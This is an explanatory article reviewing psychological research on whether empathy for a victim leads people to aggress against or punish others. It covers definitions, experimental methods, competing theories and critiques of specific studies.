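# Empathy for a victim as a cause of aggression toward others

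## What does it mean to say that empathy causes aggression?

Psychologists mostly study empathy as a source of kindness. Konrath and Grynberg (2013), in *The Positive (and Negative) Psychology of Empathy*, reviewed that research and found that people who empathize with strangers in need are more likely to help, share and give. Fewer studies examine whether feeling for one person can make someone more willing to hurt another.

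Suppose a woman tells a friend that a colleague cheated her. She wrote most of a proposal, but he submitted it under his own name and got the bonus. The friend feels sorry for her and, as she talks, starts to want the colleague to suffer, even if his suffering wouldn't get her the money or help her in any other way.

In this example, the listener is the observer, the friend is the victim, and the colleague is the accused. The word "accused" is meant to leave open whether the colleague did anything wrong, because the observer has heard only one side and the colleague may tell the story differently.

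The phrase "third party" causes confusion in this field because it can refer to either the aggressor or the target. Economists and psychologists who study "third-party punishment" mean punishment *by* a third party, so the third party is the listener. When people worry that empathy leads to aggression against third parties, they mean the colleague.

### Four things that go by the name of empathy

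Researchers have never agreed on one meaning of "empathy". The psychologist Daniel Batson, in a passage reproduced by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy, counted eight different phenomena that go by that name. Zaki (2016), in *Empathy*, uses the word broadly to mean the ability and tendency to share and understand other people's inner states, and divides it into related but distinct components, four of which matter here.

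Emotional sharing means coming to feel what the other person feels. The listener feels a little humiliated when the friend is humiliated, or gets furious when she is furious. Empathic concern is a warm feeling *for* someone in need, close to what most people call compassion or sympathy. It need not match the friend's own feeling, so a listener can have it even if she is numb or cheerful about what happened.

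Personal distress is a listener's own upset at hearing a friend describe something painful. A distressed listener wants to stop feeling bad, which changing the subject would achieve just as well as helping, while a concerned listener wants the friend to be better off.

Perspective taking is the act of imagining how someone else thinks or feels. It is a way of thinking, not an emotion, and people can do it without feeling anything for the other person, as when a negotiator considers an opponent's point of view. But it often produces empathic concern, so experimenters use it to induce that emotion.

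Most of the experiments on empathy and aggression measure empathic concern. Participants rate how compassionate, tender, softhearted or sympathetic they feel, usually from 1 to 7, with unrelated adjectives mixed in, and the researcher averages the ratings. So the claim that empathy causes aggression generally means only that more empathic concern for a victim leads to more harm to somebody else. Empathic anger, which is anger on the victim's behalf, is a separate state, and people can feel empathic concern without it.

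### Aggression, punishment and partiality

Noba's *Aggression and Violence*, a textbook chapter, gives the definition of aggression that most researchers use, as behavior intended to harm another person who does not want to be harmed. By that definition, the conversation with the friend contains no aggression, because wanting the colleague to suffer is a state of mind. If the listener then spreads a rumor about him, that is aggression, and the chapter counts gossip among the ways of harming someone through their relationships.

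The same chapter defines punishment as inflicting pain or removing pleasure for a misdeed. Aggression and punishment overlap. A fine is intentional and the person who pays it would rather not, so it meets the definition of aggression, but it is also punishment because it is imposed for a misdeed. A researcher who reports that empathy makes people "more aggressive" and one who reports that it makes them "punish wrongdoing more" could be describing the same behavior, though readers will judge it very differently depending on the wording. Punishment can also rest on mistaken information. An observer who penalizes an innocent colleague, sincerely believing him guilty, is still punishing him.

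In partiality, harm is a side effect of favoring someone. Suppose the listener runs the department and gives the friend a promotion that the colleague also wanted. The listener knew the colleague would lose out but did not intend to hurt him. One way to test for this is to imagine that the friend still benefits but the colleague is not harmed. If the colleague found a better job elsewhere the next day, a listener who only wanted to help the friend would not mind, while one who wanted the colleague to suffer would be disappointed.

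In an intermediate case, the listener sabotages the colleague's application so that the friend will get the post. The encyclopedia article *Aggression* distinguishes affective aggression, where harming the target is the main aim and anger is usually the motive, from instrumental aggression, where harm is a means to another goal. The sabotage is instrumental aggression, even though the listener only wanted to help the friend, because the plan works by harming the colleague. The article also notes that these types rarely occur in pure form and that researchers must infer motives they cannot observe. Much of the disagreement over particular experiments is about those inferences.

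### How experimenters turn empathy up and down

Finding that empathic people behave in a certain way doesn't show that empathy causes the behavior. Konrath and Grynberg make the standard distinction between dispositional empathy, a lasting trait that researchers measure with questionnaires, and situational empathy, which an experimenter can induce. Trait scores yield correlations, and people with high scores may differ from others in many other ways. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to conditions that do or don't induce empathy.

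In the usual procedure, all participants hear or read about the same person in trouble, and only their instructions differ. Researchers typically tell one group to "try to imagine how the person being interviewed feels" and the other to "try to remain objective and detached." In some experiments, participants imagine how they themselves would feel in that situation. Researchers then check ratings of compassion and sympathy to see whether the instructions worked.

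If the "imagine" group then behaves more harshly toward some other person, that doesn't show that empathizing made them harsher than they would otherwise have been. McCullough (2019) explains in *Empathy* that with only these two groups, nobody can tell whether imagining raised empathy above its usual level, staying objective lowered it, or both. The comparison needs a third group that learns about the victim but receives no advice.

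In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues (2020) collected 177 effect sizes from 85 papers whose experiments allow such comparisons. They expressed each one as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison of empathic concern | Number of comparisons | Average gap (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
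| Imagine the other's feelings vs. stay objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| No instructions vs. stay objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagine the other's feelings vs. no instructions | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |

People who received no instructions felt about as much concern as people who were trying to empathize, but people who were trying to stay objective felt less. It seems that people who pay attention to someone's suffering ordinarily feel for that person already, and that feeling less takes effort.

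The individual studies were weak. Only one of the 13 comparisons between uninstructed and objective groups was large enough to have a good chance (80% or better) of detecting the effect, and none of the 18 between "imagine" and uninstructed groups was. But when McAuliffe and colleagues ran eight further estimates designed to correct for unpublished failures, the results for these two comparisons changed little, ranging from 0.36 to 0.53 for the first and from 0.03 to 0.10 for the second. The gap between "imagine" and "objective" groups is the least certain figure, even though it draws on the most studies. Corrected estimates of it ranged from 0.05 to 0.67, and the literature contained more statistically significant results than studies of that size should have produced. McAuliffe and colleagues still think a medium-sized effect is likely, partly because the other comparisons imply one.

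Participants told to stay objective still feel rather concerned, only somewhat less so than participants given no instructions. In one preregistered experiment (the researchers had fixed their analysis in advance), the objective group averaged 5.07 on the seven-point scale of concern and the uninstructed group 5.67.

None of this refutes the causal claim. If the groups differ only in how much they feel for the victim, and the group that feels more does more harm, then empathy increased the harm. But it does affect how the finding applies to everyday life. The listener in the opening example had no instructions, and so probably resembles the "imagine" group already. Urging that listener to empathize harder might change their aggression very little, while urging detachment might reduce it quite a lot. This may not generalize far, since most of the participants were North American or Western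 European students hearing about a single victim whom the experimenters had presented as deserving of help. That description fits a wronged friend well but may not fit a stranger with a doubtful story.

### How experimenters measure harm

Researchers can't let participants injure people, so they rely on substitutes, and what a study shows depends heavily on which substitute it used.

In the hot sauce method, the participant decides how much spicy sauce another person will have to eat, typically after learning that this person dislikes spicy food. More sauce counts as more aggression, though nobody actually eats the sauce. The method dates from 1999. Its inventors, quoted in Improbable Research's *The Hot Sauce Paradigm* (2011), wanted a behavior that could cause "direct and unambiguous physical harm" with fewer ethical problems than earlier methods such as electric shocks. Saleem, Anderson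 and Barlett (2015) list it among the laboratory measures that they consider valid, but acknowledge that such measures have critics.

The intention behind a clearly harmful act is often ambiguous. Buffone and Poulin (2014), in *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others*, had participants assign from none to three teaspoons of sauce to the competitor of a person in need. Farsides (2015), in *Can empathy foster baseless aggression?*, pointed out that participants were told the study was about pain and mental performance and that the sauce was there to cause the pain. Participants therefore assigned some of the sauce simply to cooperate with the experimenter, and they may have assigned some to help the person in need win. Farsides doubts that assigning sauce for this second reason should be called aggression. The encyclopedia article's definition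 would classify it as instrumental aggression, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means.

In a third-party punishment game, an observer watches one player treat another unfairly and can pay to reduce the unfair player's earnings. In a version from van Doorn, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2018), *An exploration of third parties' preference for compensation over punishment*, Mark has $100 to divide with Rick, who has no say. Mark keeps $80 and gives Rick $20. The observer has $50 and no stake in the division. Each dollar the observer spends can either take $3 from Mark as punishment or give Rick $3 as compensation. Suppose the observer is willing to spend $20.

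| The observer's choice | Mark (accused) | Rick (victim) | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | $80 | $20 | $50 |
| Spend $20 on punishment | $20 | $20 | $30 |
| Spend $20 on compensation | $80 | $80 | $30 |

Punishing Mark and compensating Rick cost the observer the same, and either one leaves Mark and Rick with equal money. But punishment does this by destroying $60 of Mark's money, which leaves Rick no better off. An observer who cares only about Rick should therefore compensate him, while one who wants Mark to suffer for what he did should punish. This makes the game unusually good at separating concern for a victim from hostility to the accused, as long as observers can choose either option. In many studies they can only punish, so an observer who wants to do something about the unfairness has to punish, and the researcher counts them as a punisher whatever their motive.

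In one experiment by van Doorn and colleagues, 15.7% of participants punished when they could only punish or keep the money. When they could also compensate the victim, 3.9% punished, 37.3% compensated, and the rest kept the money. Such rates can differ greatly between experiments. In *Punish the Perpetrator or Compensate the Victim?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017), observers also had 50 units, and each unit they spent on punishment took away three. The participants, students in Shanghai who watched one player divide a gain with another, chose punishment in 72.7% of unfair rounds even with compensation available. They played many rounds and received real payment for a couple of them, whereas van Doorn's participants made a single decision about imaginary money. Any of these differences could have affected the rates, so it is safer to compare groups within one experiment, such as observers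 who have imagined the victim's feelings and observers who haven't.

In some studies, the participant reads about a crime and recommends a prison sentence. This measure comes closest to decisions that real institutions make, but it is weakened by the fact that the participant gives up nothing. Van Doorn and colleagues note that the studies in which people preferred punishing to compensating were ones where participants paid for neither. A recommended sentence also mixes two judgments, how bad the offense was and how much the offender ought to suffer for it. Someone who feels for the victim may ask for ten years instead of seven out of hostility, or because imagining the victim's experience made the injury seem more serious, and researchers can't tell which from the number of years.

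Some studies of mock jurors examine whether they hold the defendant responsible at all, a judgment that comes before setting a penalty. McAuliffe and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which jurors felt more sympathy for plaintiffs when their injuries were severe than when they were mild. They were also more likely to hold the defendant liable when the injuries were severe, although the evidence about the defendant was the same. The severity of an injury can be a fair reason for a larger penalty, but it is not by itself evidence about who caused the injury.

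## How can feeling for a victim turn into hostility?

Feeling sorry for a friend doesn't by itself explain wanting her colleague to suffer, because the two feelings are directed at different people. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed at least four explanations of how one leads to the other. More than one may apply to the same listener, but they differ on whether the listener must be angry, whether the colleague must have done anything wrong, and what would end the hostility.

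### Shared resentment

Adam Smith gave the oldest of these accounts in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought that people sympathize by imagining themselves in someone else's situation and feeling a fainter version of what they would feel there. A listener who imagines being in a wronged friend's place therefore comes to share some of her resentment. Smith wrote that sympathy with a sufferer's distress serves to "animate our fellow-feeling with his resentment against the offender", and that we are then glad to see him hit back and ready to help him. The victim doesn't have to feel any resentment, because when one person has killed another, we imagine the resentment the dead person would feel and share that.

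Smith also described what holds this process back. Resentment, unlike grief, has a human target, and an onlooker can imagine being that person too. Our sympathy is therefore divided between the angry person and the target, and fear for the target "damps our resentment for what the other has suffered". Until we know what provoked a man's rage, it is "more likely to exasperate us against himself than against his enemies". Even when the injury is real, we won't share the victim's resentment if we can accept the motives of whoever caused it. So if Smith is right, hearing from the colleague could make the listener less hostile without making them any less sorry for the friend.

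### Empathic anger

*I Am So Angry I Could . . . Help!* (Bringle, Hedgepath and Wall, 2018) summarizes the developmental psychologist Martin Hoffman's account, in which observers' reactions to suffering depend on who they think caused it. Someone else's suffering first sets off an unpleasant feeling called empathic distress. This becomes sympathy if the cause is unknown or nobody could have controlled it, guilt if the observer caused the suffering, and empathic anger if another person did. Observers who blame the victim feel less distress.

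How the listener feels about the friend's lost bonus depends on why she lost it. If the payroll software failed, the listener feels sorry for her. If the listener had promised to add her name to the proposal and forgot, the listener feels guilty. If the colleague took her name off, the listener gets angry at him.

In Smith's account, the onlooker shares anger that the victim feels or would feel. In Hoffman's, the observer can be angry when the victim is only distressed, so a listener might be furious on behalf of a friend who is sad. The anger depends on whom the observer believes to be responsible, so a mistaken belief should make the observer just as angry as a true one.

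### Protection

People can also harm someone for a victim's sake without being angry. According to Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathic concern makes people want the other person to be better off for that person's own sake. This usually leads to ordinary help, but sometimes a third person stands between the victim and what she needs, and harming that person may be the most effective way to help her. The listener who sabotages the colleague's application so that the friend will get the post could be acting for this reason. They might even like the colleague and regret harming him.

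Feeling for a victim can turn into hostility even when nobody has wronged the victim. In the hot sauce experiment by Buffone and Poulin, the person who received the sauce was only competing with someone in need. A protective observer should also be easy to divert from aggression, because they have no reason to prefer it to an equally good way of helping that hurts nobody.

### Side-taking

In *The Dark Sides of Empathy* (2019), Fritz Breithaupt, a scholar of German literature and cognitive science, argues that when people come across suffering in a conflict between two parties, as they often do, they pick a side before they empathize. In his account, they often choose quickly, sometimes for slight reasons, and then begin to see the conflict from that party's perspective. This perspective gives them feelings and reasons that make their choice seem right. They become more committed to it, which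 makes them empathize even more with the party they chose and less with the other.

On this view, empathy strengthens hostility that began for other reasons. This view also casts doubt on the restraint that Smith described, since an observer who has already chosen a side may never try to imagine being the opponent. Psychologists who study moral typecasting describe a related habit of seeing people as either wrongdoers or victims, seldom both.

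### Is the anger about the victim or about the wrong?

A listener's anger at the colleague might be moral outrage, which involves no empathy, rather than empathic anger. The listener would be angry because stealing credit is wrong, and would be just as angry if the victim were a stranger. The two kinds of anger are hard to tell apart in the friend's case because she has suffered both a loss and an injustice. Researchers have tried to separate them by changing who the victim is, or by changing the loss and the injustice independently.

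In *Anger at Unfairness*, Batson, Kennedy, Nord and colleagues (2007) had participants learn about unfair treatment in an exchange, and varied how much they cared about the victim by encouraging some of them to take the victim's perspective. Participants who came to care about the victim were angry at the unfairness, while those who didn't reported little anger. Batson and colleagues concluded that much of what passes for moral outrage is empathic anger. In *What elicits third-party anger?*, Landmann and Hess (2016) put the effects in this study and in a 2009 experiment on torture by the same research group at between 0.75 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is large.

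*Will Moral Outrage Stand Up?* (O'Mara, Jackson and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people are angered by unfairness itself or only by unfairness to themselves. Either the participant or a stranger was excluded from a pleasant experience, by a fair or an unfair procedure. Participants' reported anger and acts of retribution fitted personal anger and revenge, because unfairness mattered when they were the ones excluded. Moral outrage would have made them angry at the unfair procedure whoever it excluded. O'Mara and colleagues concluded that earlier writers had exaggerated how common and how powerful moral outrage is.

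Neither experiment is conclusive. O'Mara and colleagues did not include a victim whom the participants cared about, so their results bear on outrage and personal anger but can't show whether empathic anger exists. Landmann and Hess object that Batson and colleagues never varied the harm and the wrongdoing separately. Batson's participants were angry when someone they cared about was both harmed and treated unfairly, and either might have been necessary for the anger.

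Landmann and Hess therefore varied the two independently. They gave 136 visitors to a university open day what looked like a newspaper cutting about an elderly couple who had invested in a fund on a bank adviser's recommendation. In some versions, the adviser knew that the fund was risky and earned a premium for selling it. In others, even experts hadn't known of the risk. The couple either lost a lot of money or got it all back by waiting for the fund to recover. Participants then rated their anger and compassion from 1 to 5. In a second study, 85 psychology students read the same cutting and another about researchers who had reported a useless drug as effective, either by manipulating the results or by an honest mistake. The drug was for high blood pressure in the severe version and for wrinkles in the mild one.

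| Story and readers | Average anger: deliberate wrong vs. none | Average anger: severe vs. mild outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bank adviser, 136 visitors | 3.24 vs. 2.39 | No significant difference |
| Bank adviser, 85 students | 3.20 vs. 2.39 | 3.04 vs. 2.57 (not significant) |
| Drug trial, same students | 3.39 vs. 2.12 | 3.09 vs. 2.49 |

In the bank story, the visitors felt more compassion when the couple lost money (2.88) than when they didn't (2.34). The adviser's lying didn't affect their compassion, but it made them angry at him even when the couple had lost nothing. This anger looks like the moral outrage that O'Mara and colleagues had failed to find.

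The results for the drug story were less clear. Students were angrier on behalf of patients with high blood pressure than on behalf of people with wrinkles. But they also felt closer to those patients, and when Landmann and Hess adjusted for closeness, the effect of the outcome was no longer significant. Landmann and Hess suggest that identifying with the victims may matter more for anger than how badly they suffer. Another possibility is that people treat damage to health differently from damage to savings.

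The victims' losses seem to have had some effect on anger. Across both of the students' stories, Landmann and Hess estimate the effect of wrongdoing at 0.96 standard deviations and the effect of the outcome at 0.47, which is smaller than Batson's figure but well above zero. The studies could reliably detect only effects of moderate size or larger, so the bank couple's losses may have had a modest effect even though the result was not significant.

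When the adviser was honest, the couple's losses brought compassion and little else. This counts heavily against the view that any setback to someone we feel for will make us angry, but not against Hoffman's account, in which distress turns into anger only when there is somebody to blame. However, if anger grows out of distress for the victim, as Hoffman holds, a large loss should add more anger when the adviser is guilty than when he is innocent. Landmann and Hess estimated this interaction at only 0.20 standard deviations, which was not significant, a result that is awkward for his account.

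Landmann and Hess did not try to make anyone empathize, though. Their readers were thinking about strangers in a newspaper, and even those who learned that the couple had lost their money averaged only about 3 out of 5 on compassion. Landmann and Hess accept that close friends or relatives might have produced a different result. There is also no agreed explanation of why an unfair exclusion left O'Mara's participants unmoved while a crooked adviser angered these readers. Deliberate fraud may be a worse offense than keeping someone from a pleasant experience, or people who read about a scandal may report the indignation they think it deserves.

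### How much the victim matters to the observer

If closeness is what matters, people should get angrier at the same offense when they value the victim more. *Moral violations that target more valued victims elicit more anger* (Fan, Molho and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 847 American online workers. Each was randomly assigned to think of a close friend, an acquaintance or someone they disliked. They then chose repeatedly between money for themselves and money for that person, and the researchers used these choices to calculate how much each participant would give up for the other person to get a dollar. The average was 68 cents for a friend, 34 cents for an acquaintance and roughly nothing for a disliked person.

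Participants next imagined that this person had suffered one of 12 offenses, such as theft, property damage or a slap. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how well a set of angry faces matched their own feelings, and how much they wanted to confront or attack the offender directly or harm him indirectly, for example through gossip.

| Imagined victim | Anger | Wish to aggress directly | Wish to aggress indirectly |
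|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | 5.60 | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Acquaintance | 4.93 | 3.02 | 3.48 |
| Disliked person | 3.62 | 2.28 | 2.64 |

The link between value and anger held when Fan and colleagues adjusted for how wrong each participant judged the offense. Outrage alone doesn't easily explain this, because two people who agree on how wrong a theft was should be equally outraged by it. The link also held among people thinking about the same kind of relationship. For example, participants who valued their friend more were angrier than those who valued their friend less.

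A second study followed 360 students in Amsterdam over four weekly sessions. Fan and colleagues asked them to rank in their minds the 100 people closest to them and to think of number 1, 10, 20 or 40, instead of using labels like "friend". Valuing the person more was again associated with more anger and a stronger wish to aggress directly, but the relations were weaker than in the first study (0.16 rather than 0.35 in standardized units for anger, and 0.19 rather than 0.25 for direct aggression). Value had no detectable relation to indirect aggression. Perhaps observers risk a confrontation only for people who matter to them.

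Participants only imagined the offenses and reported their wishes, and even when the victim was a close friend, the average wish to aggress fell below the middle of the scale. Fan and colleagues also did not measure empathic concern, which is different from valuing someone. Their findings fit Hoffman's account if people are more distressed when those they value suffer. They fit Breithaupt's equally well, because someone who imagines a thief robbing their best friend is already on the friend's side.

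Taken together, the studies suggest that observers get angry mainly when somebody has done wrong, and that how angry they get depends partly on who suffered.

### Does the anger serve the victim?

People who are angry on a victim's behalf might not be motivated by the victim's welfare. Cairo (2020), in *Empathic Anger and Personal Anger in Response to Fairness Violations*, asked whether empathic anger is altruistic, as Batson holds empathic concern to be. If it is, angry observers should want to help the victim and be willing to give something up to do so.

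In the first of three experiments, 150 adults wrote about a time they were angry about something that had happened to them, a time they were angry about something that had happened to someone else, or their grocery shopping. They then listed things they would like to do right away. Those who recalled anger for someone else devoted about 8 percentage points more of their list to kind or helpful activities than those who recalled anger for themselves, and about 10 points more to hostile activities than those who wrote about grocery shopping. How angry participants felt accounted for part of the increase in hostility but not for the increase in helpfulness. The people they had written about were often friends and relatives.

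The other two experiments used strangers. Participants believed they were working in a group of three, but the other two members, Alex and Taylor, were computer programs. Alex divided up a dull job of describing photos and took none. The participant got 10 photos, and Taylor got 20 in one condition and 5 in the other. Alex then divided a second batch, giving Taylor and the participant 20 each and again taking none. Participants could then change one person's workload or leave everything as it was.

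Hardly anyone helped Taylor. Among the online participants who had seen Taylor fare worst, 35 gave Alex more work, 32 reduced their own and 2 changed Taylor's. Among those who had fared worst themselves, 39 gave Alex more work, 19 reduced their own and 3 changed Taylor's. The difference between the two groups was not reliable. Most of those who gave Alex more work assigned close to 20 photos, so it is debatable whether they were punishing Alex or just evening things out.

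In the third experiment, 219 students could change a workload only by giving up raffle tickets or, in another condition, credit toward a psychology course. Over half of those who had to give up raffle tickets gave Alex more work. Among those who had to give up course credit, which students valued far more, the most common choice was to do nothing. Only seven of the 219 students helped Taylor.

Cairo concludes that empathic anger is not altruistic. That may be true, but these two experiments are a weak test of it, because the participants felt almost no empathy. Among the students who had watched Alex overload Taylor, empathic concern averaged 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their anger was unrelated to it. These students also had a grievance of their own, since Alex had just handed them 20 photos. Cairo acknowledges both problems. The experiments do show that people will act against someone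 who treats others unfairly even when they feel very little for the victim, so an observer who punishes may not be doing so out of empathy.

Bringle and colleagues found that, among 152 American students, those who scored higher on empathic anger rated themselves as less aggressive (a correlation of −0.25). But the items in their empathic anger scale describe people whose anger makes them volunteer or want to help, as in "Problems like discrimination make me so mad that I want to help." Someone whose anger at injustice makes them want to hurt the culprit would have trouble scoring high. An older scale by Vitaglione and Barnett measures only whether people get angry when others are hurt. Higher scores on that scale went with a stronger wish both to help victims and to punish.

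A victim's story can provoke sadness as well as anger. In two studies reported in *Moral anger, disgust, but also sadness* (Vives, Thébault Guiochon and colleagues, 2026), participants read one-line descriptions of an offense that put either the victim or the perpetrator first, such as "A person is tripped by someone on the street" or "A person trips someone on the street." They then saw a face and pressed a key to say whether they would expect its expression from an onlooker. In the first study, with 173 people, those who read the victim's version expected sadness as often as anger, while those who read the perpetrator's version expected anger more, with odds about two and a half times as high.

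Vives and colleagues report that sadness stood out again in a second study of 139 people, but the published odds ratios seem inconsistent with that. If they are read in the same way as those of the first study, anger was slightly ahead of sadness in the victim's version, and there was no reliable difference between the two in the perpetrator's. The first study only partly supported the original prediction that attention to the victim would favor anger and attention to the perpetrator disgust, and the second did not support it. Participants judged what onlookers could be expected to feel, so the results are about social expectations and may not match people's actual emotions.

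Still, sadness might hold hostility back. In Cairo's first experiment, sadder participants listed fewer hostile activities once Cairo adjusted for their anger. Listeners who attend closely to a friend's suffering could become more sad than angry. They might then want to comfort her and give little thought to the colleague.

### What each route predicts

The routes from empathy to hostility lead to different predictions about whom an observer will harm and what would prevent the harm. The comparison should include moral outrage, because it can produce the same behavior without empathy.

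| Route | Whom the observer turns against | What should weaken the hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resentment | The person whom the victim resents, or would resent | Sympathy for that person too, or doubt about the provocation |
| Empathic anger | Whoever the observer thinks caused the suffering | Learning that nobody caused it, or that the victim did |
| Protection | Anyone who stands in the victim's way, guilty or not | A harmless way of helping, or news that the victim is safe |
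| Side-taking | Whoever is on the other side | Little, once the observer has chosen |
| Moral outrage | Whoever broke the rule, whoever suffered | Learning that nobody broke a rule |

An experimenter can test whether empathy adds anything to outrage by keeping the offense the same and changing only how much observers feel for the victim. Outrage should then stay level while the other kinds of hostility rise. But a harsher penalty wouldn't prove that the observers were angrier, because feeling for the victim might also have led them to think worse of the accused's character.

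The game with Mark and Rick can help distinguish anger from a wish to protect the victim, as long as observers can compensate the victim as well as punish the offender. But an observer who wants to protect the victim might still punish the offender to deter the next offense.

To test whether observers take sides before they empathize, researchers need to record whom observers favor before asking them to imagine the victim's feelings. If Breithaupt is right, imagining those feelings should increase hostility to the accused mainly among observers who already leaned toward the victim. If Hoffman is right, it should also increase hostility among observers who had no preference, provided they blame the accused.

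People can blame someone who has done nothing wrong. A participant who learns that a competitor stands to win money that someone in distress needs may partly blame the competitor for that distress and get angry. Harm to an innocent competitor is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that participants were acting to protect the victim. To rule out anger, researchers have to measure how angry participants were at the competitor and whether they held the competitor responsible, as well as how much harm they did.

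## Does empathy for a victim make people punish a wrongdoer more harshly?

Suppose the colleague really did put his own name on the friend's proposal, and a manager who knows this has to choose a penalty. Will the manager choose a harsher one if they feel sorry for the friend?

Studies give different answers depending on what they measure. People who feel sorrier for a particular victim usually want a heavier penalty for whoever hurt that victim. But people who are compassionate in general don't spend more of their own money on punishing, and they tend to help the victim when they can. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it remains unclear whether feeling for the victim causes the harshness.

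### Feeling sorry for a particular victim

Camara, Sel and Hanel (2025), in *When empathy leads to aggression*, found one of the strongest links between empathy for a victim and punishment. They showed participants short animations, each made of three still pictures, in which one person hurt another on purpose, hurt another by accident, or deliberately damaged an object. Participants couldn't see anyone's face, so they judged from body language. After each animation, they answered whether the act was deliberate. They then rated from 0 to 100 how sorry they felt for the victim and for the perpetrator, how mean the perpetrator was, and how harshly they would punish the perpetrator.

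The first study had 110 participants, mostly students at the University of Essex, and the second had 310 people recruited online in the United Kingdom. The average punishment for harming a person was much higher when the harm was deliberate (55 in the first study and 59 in the second) than when it was accidental (21 and 18). Even for the same kind of harm, participants who felt sorrier for the victims wanted harsher punishment.

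| Kind of harm | Association between concern and punishment | Part that ran through "meanness" | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, 110 participants | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Accidental, same participants | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Deliberate, 310 participants | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Accidental, same participants | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

These figures are in standard deviations. An association of 0.70 means that participants whose concern was one standard deviation above average tended to choose a punishment 0.70 standard deviations above average. This is a very strong relation for social psychology.

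Camara and colleagues estimated how much of each association the perpetrator's perceived meanness accounted for. It was a little under half for deliberate harm in the first study and about three quarters in the other three cases. For deliberate harm in the second study, their estimates leave a small remainder that is reliably above zero, although they describe meanness as accounting for the whole association. So a manager who feels for the friend may come to see the colleague as a nasty person and punish him partly for that. This is most worrying when the harm was an accident, since an accident is poor evidence of a nasty character.

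How sorry participants felt for the perpetrator explained almost none of the link. This is surprising if Adam Smith was right that sympathy for the target of resentment restrains it, but participants' sympathy for perpetrators of deliberate harm was too low to vary much, averaging 17 out of 100 in the first study and 11 in the second. Sympathy for a wrongdoer does seem to matter when people have some. In *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims’ evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes*, people who had been treated badly rated how appropriate an outsider's response to the violator was. When they felt empathic concern for the violator, their average rating of full punishment fell from 5.79 to 3.94, and their rating of no punishment rose from 1.35 to 2.53.

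Camara and colleagues measured concern but did not change it, so judging the attacker to be mean may have increased concern for the victim, rather than the reverse. Splitting the association into parts doesn't show which came first, because the same numbers could arise if judgments of meanness produced both the concern and the wish to punish.

Another problem is that participants in the second study recognized the accidents as accidents only 55.5% of the time. Anyone who mistook an accident for an attack would probably have felt sorrier for the victim, thought the perpetrator meaner and wanted a harsher punishment. These mistakes would produce an association between concern and punishment even if concern had no effect on punishment. Camara and colleagues also did not preregister their design or analysis.

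The second study included a questionnaire on callous-unemotional traits, which include lack of empathy, lack of guilt and shallow emotion. Participants rated themselves on statements such as "I do not care who I hurt to get what I want." Camara and colleagues had wondered whether callous people might judge more impartially because a victim's suffering sways them less. For deliberate harm, the link between concern and punishment was somewhat weaker among more callous participants. But these participants also favored harsher punishment overall, so a severe penalty does not show that the person who chose it cared about the victim.

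The pattern is similar for grave real-world wrongs. Pfattheicher, Sassenrath and Keller (2019), in *Compassion magnifies third-party punishment*, asked people about wrongs such as terrorist attacks, sexual assault and war. According to AllPsych's *More Compassionate People Can Prefer Harsher Punishments*, those who had more compassion for the victims tended to endorse harsher punishments for the perpetrators. In further experiments, people with more compassion felt more moral outrage, and greater outrage went with wanting harsher punishment. This held for events that involved a lot of injustice but not for those that involved little.

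The results AllPsych describes are associations. They are consistent with compassion causing harsher punishment, which the word "magnifies" in the title implies, but they don't establish it. Reported outrage rose with compassion, so some of that outrage may have been empathic anger.

### Pity and anger

Feeling sorry for the friend and being angry at the colleague may affect the manager's decision differently. In his doctoral dissertation, *Empathic anger is a predictor of punishing and helping behaviors* (1998), Vitaglione developed measures of anger felt on behalf of a victim. In one of its five studies, people who felt more of this anger were more likely both to help the victim and to punish the wrongdoer. In another, he asked how much time people would volunteer for each, and he reports that anger increased helping but reports no such effect on punishing.

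Vitaglione and Barnett's 2003 article linked anger on a victim's behalf to wanting both to help the victim and to punish the wrongdoer. It also relied on what people said they would do.

Dimitroff, Harrod and colleagues, in *Third-Party Punishment Following Observed Social Rejection*, observed behavior instead. Each of 83 volunteers at the University of Chicago recorded a video about their morning routine and watched videos of two other people, whom they believed to be in nearby rooms. One of these two was the judge. The volunteer and the judge each rated how likable the third person was, and the volunteer read the judge's ratings, which the experimenters had written in advance. These were 90% positive in one condition and 27% positive in the other.

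Each participant then controlled a noise blast that each of the other two would supposedly hear after making mistakes in a memory game, and divided $10 among all three of them. When the judge had been harsh, participants gave the judge louder blasts than the victim (a difference of 0.51 standard deviations) and less money (0.40). When the judge had been kind, they treated the two about the same.

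At the end, participants reported whether they felt sorry for the victim and whether they felt upset with the judge. Those who were upset gave the judge louder blasts than they gave the victim. Feeling sorry for the victim did not significantly predict the difference between the two in volume or money. Dimitroff and colleagues take this as evidence that empathic anger motivates people to punish.

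Anger may well matter more than pity, but the comparison favored anger. The analysis combined participants who had seen the harsh ratings with those who had seen the kind ones. Which ratings they saw explained 43% of the variation in how upset they were but only 12% of the variation in how sorry they felt. Being upset was therefore a much better sign that a participant had witnessed a rejection, and it would have predicted punishment for that reason even if anger itself had no effect. The two feelings also had a correlation of 0.52, and Dimitroff and colleagues never included both in one analysis to see what each added.

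The study also doesn't rule out an effect of pity. Feeling sorry accounted for about 7% of the variation in how participants treated the two people in the noise game, which psychologists would usually call a medium-sized effect, but the sample was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. Participants reported their feelings only after the games, so some may have inferred that they had been angry from having just blasted someone with noise.

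The University of Chicago press release *Bystanders may be more likely to punish bullies than help victims* reported that observers were more inclined to punish the rejecter than to help the victim. The experiment gives little basis for that comparison. In the noise game, participants could help the victim only by sparing them some noise. In the money game, a dollar withheld from the judge could go to the victim, so a single choice could be punishment, help or both.

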